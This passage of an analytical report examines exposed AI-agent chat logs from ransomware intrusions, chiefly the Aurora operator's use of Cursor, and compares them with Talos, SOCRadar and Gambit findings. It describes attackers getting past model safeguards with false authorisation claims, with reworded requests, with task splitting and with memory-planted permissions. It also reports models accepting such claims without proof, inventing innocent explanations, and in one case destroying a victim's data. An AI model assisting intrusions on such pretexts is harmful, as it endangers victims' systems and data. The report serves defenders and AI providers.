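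## What security experts said the attacks showed

Most security experts who commented on the Aurora sessions, or on similar ones, concluded that AI mainly saves intruders time on familiar work. Nearly all of them work for companies that sell security products or services, including Gambit and CloudSEK, and alarming findings about AI can bring such companies customers. This commercial interest does not make the findings false, but it is a reason to trust the experts' descriptions of the files more than their estimates and forecasts. Reuters journalists read part of the logs themselves, but no academic or government agency is known to have published an assessment of the sessions.

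### How much faster the agent made the hackers

According to Ya Libnan, Eyal Sela of Gambit told Reuters that the agent "probably helps them get 30, 40, 50 percent faster" because the hackers could skip steps they would otherwise have to do manually. The 50 percent figure could mean that ten hours of manual work takes about 6.7 hours, if the hackers work 1.5 times as fast, or 5 hours, if they save half the time.

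| Sela's figure | Ten hours of manual work, if it means speed | Ten hours of manual work, if it means time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 7.7 hours | 7 hours |
| 40 percent | 7.1 hours | 6 hours |
| 50 percent | 6.7 hours | 5 hours |

This is one analyst's estimate, and Reuters did not report any timings behind it or say which parts of an attack it covers. Aurora's hackers broke in and deployed the ransomware themselves, so the agent could speed up only the work in between. If that work took six hours of a ten-hour attack, doing it 50 percent faster would cut it to four hours and shorten the whole attack by 20 percent, to eight hours.

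Gambit found that most commands failed at first, which is compatible with Sela's account because an agent can save time even when it often fails. The agent revised its own failed commands, so the operator spent less effort on failures than they would have working manually, though some of the agent's attempts never succeeded.

The agent might also have freed the operator to attack another company while it worked, which could raise the number of victims even if each attack took as long as before. The logs give only limited support for this. CloudSEK describes unusually sustained back-and-forth between the operator and Cursor in the sessions it recovered, which suggests that the operator was often paying attention. But Sophos, which studied different traces, found that the agents needed little human input.

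CloudSEK has a timestamped record of more than twenty intrusions by the same operator, of which only seven to ten are known to have involved Cursor. Researchers might be able to better estimate how much the agent helped by comparing how long the operator took to reach the same point with and without it. The comparison could still understate the agent's usefulness if the operator used Cursor for the hardest networks. Neither CloudSEK nor Gambit is known to have published such a comparison.

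### Whether the hackers needed the help

Sophos concluded that AI can reduce the technical skill an attack requires, Markovic reports. This may be true in general, but the operator in CloudSEK's record was not a beginner. The operator had written add-ons for a common network-testing tool, documented them in Russian and rebuilt one set of attack tools as a separate program. The rest of the collection contained code for exploiting at least a dozen software flaws, most of it copied unchanged from what other people had published.

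Aurora's operator therefore already had access to the victims, ready-made tools and enough skill to adapt some of the tools. The agent may still have helped with unfamiliar tasks, and CloudSEK found that the operator increasingly relied on it to plan new attacks. But the published findings do not show that the operator would have failed without it, and Reuters could not determine how much the agent contributed.

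The agent's own messages do not establish how much the AI did. Reuters found that it answered the hacker's terse instructions cheerfully, with emojis. After finding a vulnerable machine at the German manufacturer, it recommended a well-known attack tool and rated the chance of success as very high, but its predictions often failed. Counting successes from such messages could therefore overstate what the AI did, and reports from the victims' machines would be better evidence.

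Cisco Talos, the network equipment maker's threat research group, has warned that AI's effect on attacks is hard to quantify because finished malware rarely shows how AI contributed. Chat logs partly solve this because they record what the attacker asked for and what the AI did, but they can't show what the attacker would have achieved without AI.

### How Aurora compares with other attackers

Cisco Talos published the broadest comparison on 4 August 2026, about three weeks before the Aurora story. Its researchers collected logs that AI programs, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Gemini, leave on the computers where they run. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) explains that the hackers had accidentally exposed these files online, as Aurora's operator did. Talos calls the collection "significant" but does not give its total size. Talos grouped the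 activity into writing malicious software, scaling up criminal operations and searching for software flaws, and described individual cases.

| Activity | What Talos recovered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Building tools to flood websites with traffic | Prompts from a long conversation | The model objected strongly only after it had supplied the basic tools |
| Testing tens of millions of email addresses | Five sessions | A working system with persistent faults |
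| Collecting passwords and keys from web servers | Instruction files, tools and results, but no conversation | Data from 54 targets |
| Testing Brazilian websites, perhaps partly for clients | 64 sessions with more than 500 commands | About 1.9 million password guesses at one site, none successful |
| Getting free access to AI and camera services | Two sessions with more than 4,200 actions | Access to camera recordings, but a failed attempt to take over a server |

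Talos found that most attackers got past the models' safeguards with simple claims, such as that they owned the target or were taking part in a hacking contest. In the email case, the model first called the project close to phishing. But when the operator said the addresses belonged to former users of the operator's own website, the model accepted this without proof and invented an innocent explanation for evidence that contradicted it. Aurora's false claim of a test worked similarly, so the agent's behaviour in those sessions was not unusual.

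The attackers' skill also made a large difference. Beginners could build malicious tools with AI but struggled to improve or repair them, while experts used it to create sophisticated attack systems. One such system, Hephaestus, divided attacks among more than a dozen specialised agents and ran them without human help, from the first survey of a target to lasting access. Aurora's operator, who already knew how to attack a network and used AI for parts of the work, falls between these two groups.

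The study is less useful for judging how common such attacks are. Talos says that attackers' use of AI is "exploding", but it does not publish counts over time to show this. Its collection also leaves out attackers who protected their files. The study may make safeguards look weaker than they are, because someone who gives up after a refusal leaves a short log that is less likely to become a case study. Talos could not always tell a criminal from an authorised tester.

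Aurora looks typical in how its operator misled the model and left the logs exposed, but the work the operator wanted from the agent looks less typical. The agent worked inside company networks that a ransomware affiliate had already entered, while Talos's cases mostly involve building tools, running scams and finding flaws in websites. Anthropic's study of the accounts it had banned also found few people using AI to move between machines in a network.

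A closer match appeared in October, in the security company SOCRadar's study of 133 sessions, containing 8,257 messages, from a Russian-speaking operator who worked with affiliates of the ransomware groups INC and The Gentlemen. According to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026), an AI agent carried out the intrusions while a person wrote instructions for each victim and reviewed every step. When a model refused a request, the operator reworded it to look like authorised security testing. SOCRadar also found mixed results against large companies' security software.

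The operator in the SOCRadar case gave AI a larger role than the operator in the Aurora case did and used it on a larger scale, targeting an estimated 62 organisations. This operator used a different coding agent, OpenCode, and reached commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many model providers. A weakness in Cursor alone therefore does not explain the similarity between the cases.

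### The "cat-and-mouse game"

Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, told Reuters that the attacks showed a "cat-and-mouse game" between AI companies and malicious users. That is a fair description of a longer period, in which Anthropic has added new safeguards to its models and attackers have looked for ways around them. But it fits the 28 Aurora sessions poorly, because the operator used much the same false claim for six weeks and nothing in the published accounts suggests that Cursor or Anthropic forced a change of method.

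Sophos linked the group's later use of other developers' models to a possible change of task, though it could look like an attempt to escape Anthropic's safeguards. The operator in SOCRadar's case also repeated an old trick. Simpson's comparison may therefore make the attackers seem more inventive, and the failed safeguards harder to improve, than the evidence supports.

In a newsletter about the language of security, Cisco Talos warned that metaphors can shape how people understand a threat. It also argued that overreaction can divert money and staff from more urgent problems, and that playing down incidents can hide failures until they cause more damage. The warning applies to headlines about "AI-boosted" hacking, though Talos was not writing about Simpson. A company that bought a product to detect AI but left its backups exposed would have misunderstood how Aurora's attacks worked.

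Simpson also called AI-assisted hacking the new normal and said, "We'll see more and more of this all the time." Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, described a later campaign in which agents attacked online shops almost without supervision. Between 10 and 15 September, the attacker launched 105 attack projects and gained at least some access to 27 or more companies. The campaign obtained at least 600,000 unexpired credit card records from two companies. In one case, the agent's clean-up routine destroyed a victim's data.

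That campaign was much more automated than Aurora's. Sela based the findings partly on stolen data and on malicious code that Gambit found on the shops' websites, which is stronger evidence than an agent's claim of success. But some of the evidence came from the AI's own reports, and Sela called the account interim. Simpson's forecast and this discovery both came from Gambit, so the discovery is not an independent test of the forecast.

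Evidence from other companies suggests that "new normal" was an exaggeration, at least for the attacks they investigated. In November, *3AM Hits European Schools*, by Baciu of the security company Bitdefender, described a ransomware attack in which a person did some of the work and an AI agent did the rest. Bitdefender said it had not investigated a case of this kind before. It might have missed earlier ones, but a large security company would probably have recognised more of them if they were already routine.

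Sophos staff tagged 86 of the company's cases from July 2025 to June 2026 as involving AI. After reviewing each one, Sophos confirmed that attackers had used AI in 34 of them, or about 40 percent. The true number could be higher, because an attacker's use of AI often leaves no trace on the victim's network. Simpson was probably right to expect more cases, but published counts are a poor measure of how fast such cases are increasing.

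### Advice to defenders

After the Aurora reports, Vali Cyber, which sells protection for virtual-machine hosts, advised companies to look for an intruder's behaviour instead of signs of AI. It recommended watching logins, commands, network traffic and the systems that administrators use to manage other machines. This advice suits attacks like Aurora's, in which victims could see the intruder's actions but not the agent behind them.

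An agent's failures can help defenders, since each failed login or blocked command may trigger an alert. The hackers knew this, and in one instruction that Sophos recovered, an operator told the agent to stop guessing administrators' passwords and use quieter methods.

Sophos said that existing defences still work against such attacks if companies respond quickly. It recommended installing updates on machines reachable from the internet, using login methods that resist phishing, and monitoring alerts from security software. Its technology chief, John Peterson, had made a similar point in July, before the Aurora sessions became public. He said in a statement from Sophos (2026) that attackers still needed a way in and still had to move through the network, but that the speed of attacks had changed.

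A modest increase in speed, like the one Sela estimated, matters most to companies whose defences were only just fast enough. Suppose an intruder needs ten hours to take control of a network by hand, and the victim's security team responds eight hours after the first alert. The team would normally stop the attack with two hours to spare. If the agent makes the intruder 30 percent faster, the attack takes about 7.7 hours and succeeds roughly 20 minutes before the team acts. A team that responds in one hour would still stop the faster attack, while one that takes two days would be too late even without the agent's help.

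CloudSEK gave the most detailed advice, and much of it concerns identity systems, which control who can log in and what they may do. Aurora's operator repeatedly tried to turn an ordinary account into an administrator account. CloudSEK recommended:

- checking the settings of the service that issues digital certificates, because mistakes there can let an ordinary user obtain an administrator's rights
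- removing old operating systems or isolating them from the rest of the network
- using long passwords for the accounts that programs run under
- protecting passwords saved in browsers
- resetting the central directory's master password twice after a suspected takeover, since a single reset can leave the previous one usable

Backups need separate protection because a victim who can restore its files has less reason to pay. CloudSEK advised keeping them on a separate part of the network, with passwords that do not work anywhere else, so that an intruder who gains administrator access to the main network does not automatically control the backups. Sophos found an instruction for the agent to locate backup and storage servers, so these systems were a target.

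The same instruction covered the victim's virtualisation systems. A virtual-machine host is a physical computer that runs many virtual ones, so an attacker who controls it can disable dozens of a company's servers at once. Aurora had a version of its ransomware for such hosts. Infosecurity Magazine reports that this version encrypted the virtual machines but left the host able to start, so the victim could read the ransom demand.

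Security software often runs inside the virtual machines and cannot monitor the host beneath them. Kaspersky's *ESXi ransomware* (2026), about attacks on a widely used kind of host, also describes the host layer as hard to monitor. Companies can reduce the risk by limiting who can manage the hosts and sending the hosts' activity logs to a separate system.

None of this advice is specific to AI. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, commenting on a different ransomware case in which an AI agent appears to have acted more independently, expected attackers to keep exploiting familiar weaknesses, such as missing updates and excessive privileges. Security companies have a commercial reason to recommend monitoring and other protection, and to stress the danger of AI. But the advice on identity systems, backups and hosts addresses what the operator did, and a company can follow much of it without buying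 a new product.

### Advice to AI companies

Experts' advice to AI companies was much less specific. Talos said the main difficulty was supporting legitimate security work without helping criminals. It did not propose a detailed solution, but its cases suggest some improvements.

Providers should not let a model treat a user's claim of permission as proof. In some of Talos's logs, models required a written agreement or a link to a company's programme for reporting flaws before continuing. This was better than accepting the claim, but they did so inconsistently. One model refused to attack a live website without written authorisation, yet in other conversations the same user got help with password attacks by claiming to own the site.

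Talos also found an apparently legitimate researcher whose instructions listed which machines could be tested, which were off limits and which methods the target's owner had ruled out. A tool maker could require such a list and stop its agent from connecting to anything else. Even a list not confirmed with the owner would let the company notice when a user's targets kept changing or did not match the claimed job.

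Safeguards also need to cover more than a single request. Hephaestus avoided refusals by giving each agent a small task that looked harmless and describing it in neutral words. Another attacker wrote a false claim of authorisation into the AI's saved memory, so it applied to every new session. A provider that reviewed only the latest prompt could miss both methods. Providers should also be as suspicious of saved instructions as they are of new claims.

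Even good safeguards would not stop every attacker. When a model refused to help a Spanish-speaking attacker in Talos's study, the attacker switched to one without such safeguards and got much further. But Axios reports that the hackers in the study mostly used closed models, which companies run on their own servers and do not release for download. Those companies could therefore have seen and blocked much of the activity.
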